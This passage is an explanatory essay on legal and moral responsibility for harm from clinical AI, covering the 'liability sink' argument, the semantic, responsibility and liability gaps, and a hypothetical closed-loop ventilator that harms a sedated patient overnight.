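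Fotheringham and Smith similarly conclude in *Accidental injustice* that English and Welsh courts would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm arising from software defects. These conclusions are predictions about the law, not findings from decided cases. Medical Protection illustrates its concerns with two invented patients and says it may take years for the volume and nature of claims to become clear. It defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in shifting liability to manufacturers. In the paper's statement of interests, Lawton declares himself "a potential liability sink".

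One remedy Lawton and colleagues favour is for the software to show the predicted risk of reintubation if the patient is extubated today or tomorrow, without recommending either. The doctor would combine this with what she and the patient know. They accept that she would still be liable, but she would understand the decision she was liable for. This may help with extubation, though a wrong prediction can mislead people as badly as a wrong recommendation, as it did the nursing students in the Ohio State experiment.

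Lawton and colleagues describe another proposal, from Smith and Fotheringham, that clinicians and software companies share an insurance scheme. Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that a patient would have to prove that the system was defective but not that anyone was careless. The Law Commission is reviewing product liability and planned to consult in the second half of 2026. Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims* quotes the health department as saying that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, is drafting guidance on AI liability.

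### Three gaps

Burton, Habli and colleagues offer a broader explanation in *Mind the Gaps* (2020), which grew out of a 2018 meeting of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and doctors. Zoe Porter, a philosopher and co-author, told the University of York she was surprised that people in law and safety engineering had found the same kind of gaps as she had in ethics. The paper distinguishes three such gaps.

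The semantic gap is the difference between what people want a system to do and what they manage to specify. In the imagined case, people want the ventilator to wean each patient at the right time, but the company could specify only a reward and a set of records. These left out the woman's cough, and the records contained few patients of her age.

The responsibility gap is moral. People normally blame someone who controlled what happened and knew, or should have known, what it might lead to. The engineers who controlled the policy knew nothing about this woman. Her doctor knew her but had no control over how the policy reached its rating. The engineers and the doctor can therefore each truthfully say that part of what went wrong was beyond their control.

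The liability gap arises when the injured person has no workable route to compensation, which can happen even when someone is clearly to blame. A no-fault insurance scheme could close the gap without requiring anyone to be at fault, so the woman's family could receive money without settling who is morally responsible.

The semantic gap contributes to the other two. If the company could have specified the right time to extubate, the family could compare the ventilator's message with that specification to determine whether the message was a defect or correct advice that the doctor applied badly.

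### Should the person who can override answer for the decision?

A simple reply to the liability sink argument is that the doctor removed the tube by choice. Doctors rely on blood analysers and heart monitors whose workings they could not explain, and nobody thinks this excuses them from examining the patient. Lawton and colleagues report that NHS guidance in England requires a healthcare professional to take the final decision. If doctors did not have to answer for following a machine, they would have less reason to check it.

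For this extubation, the reply is largely right. Removing a tube is a separate physical act, the patient was stable, and the doctor had time to ask the patient to cough. She should answer for not doing so, but not necessarily alone. The company knew, or could have known, that its training data contained few older patients, and did not tell her. If she had tested the cough, found it adequate and extubated because the message settled a close decision, the missing information would be the more important failure.

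The reply is much weaker for the closed loop. Suppose the woman is still on the ventilator the night before, and a nurse caring for two patients gives her morphine. Between 2 am and 4 am the policy lowers her pressure support from 12 to 8 in two steps. Her exhaled carbon dioxide stays within the limits and no alarm sounds, but the level in her blood climbs until her heart stops. The nurse could have switched the automation off at any time, but to do so for a good reason, she would have had to notice the changes, suspect that the readings were misleading and believe she was allowed to intervene.

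An off switch lets the nurse stop the machine, but she still needs some way to know when to use it. Lawton and colleagues give the example of cars in which Tesla's Autopilot handed back control less than a second before a collision. The driver was formally in charge but could do almost nothing. The nurse had two hours to act, but she received no signal that she was needed.

The clinician who switches the automation on can fairly be held responsible for choosing an unsuitable patient or ignoring a warning in the instructions. If she were also responsible for every later change, she would be answering for choices that the company designed the ventilator to make without her. The NHS rule about the final decision raises the same problem, because a closed loop can satisfy it only if switching the system on counts as the final decision about everything it does afterwards.

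The liability sink argument also changes in a closed loop. Lawton and colleagues wrote mainly about software whose recommendations a clinician accepts or rejects. The nurse had no recommendation to accept, so negligence would be harder to prove against her than against the doctor who removed the tube. Lawton and colleagues expect that systems with no clinician nearby to absorb liability will test the law. In Great Britain, the family might be left with a difficult product claim, or a claim that the hospital's staffing was unsafe. As automation increases, the problem could become that the family has nobody to claim from, rather than that the wrong person is blamed.

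It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party could have changed. The company controlled the training data, the limits on the policy and the alarms. The hospital chose how many patients each nurse had. The nurse was responsible for entering the morphine into the ventilator or telling a doctor about it, if the instructions required that. To assign responsibility this way, investigators need a record of what happened. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log mode changes, adjustments, clinicians' interventions and anything users enter. In the case of the woman who received morphine, investigators would also need to know what the screen displayed at 2 am, because they could learn from a log of button presses that the nurse did nothing, but not whether she had any reason to act.
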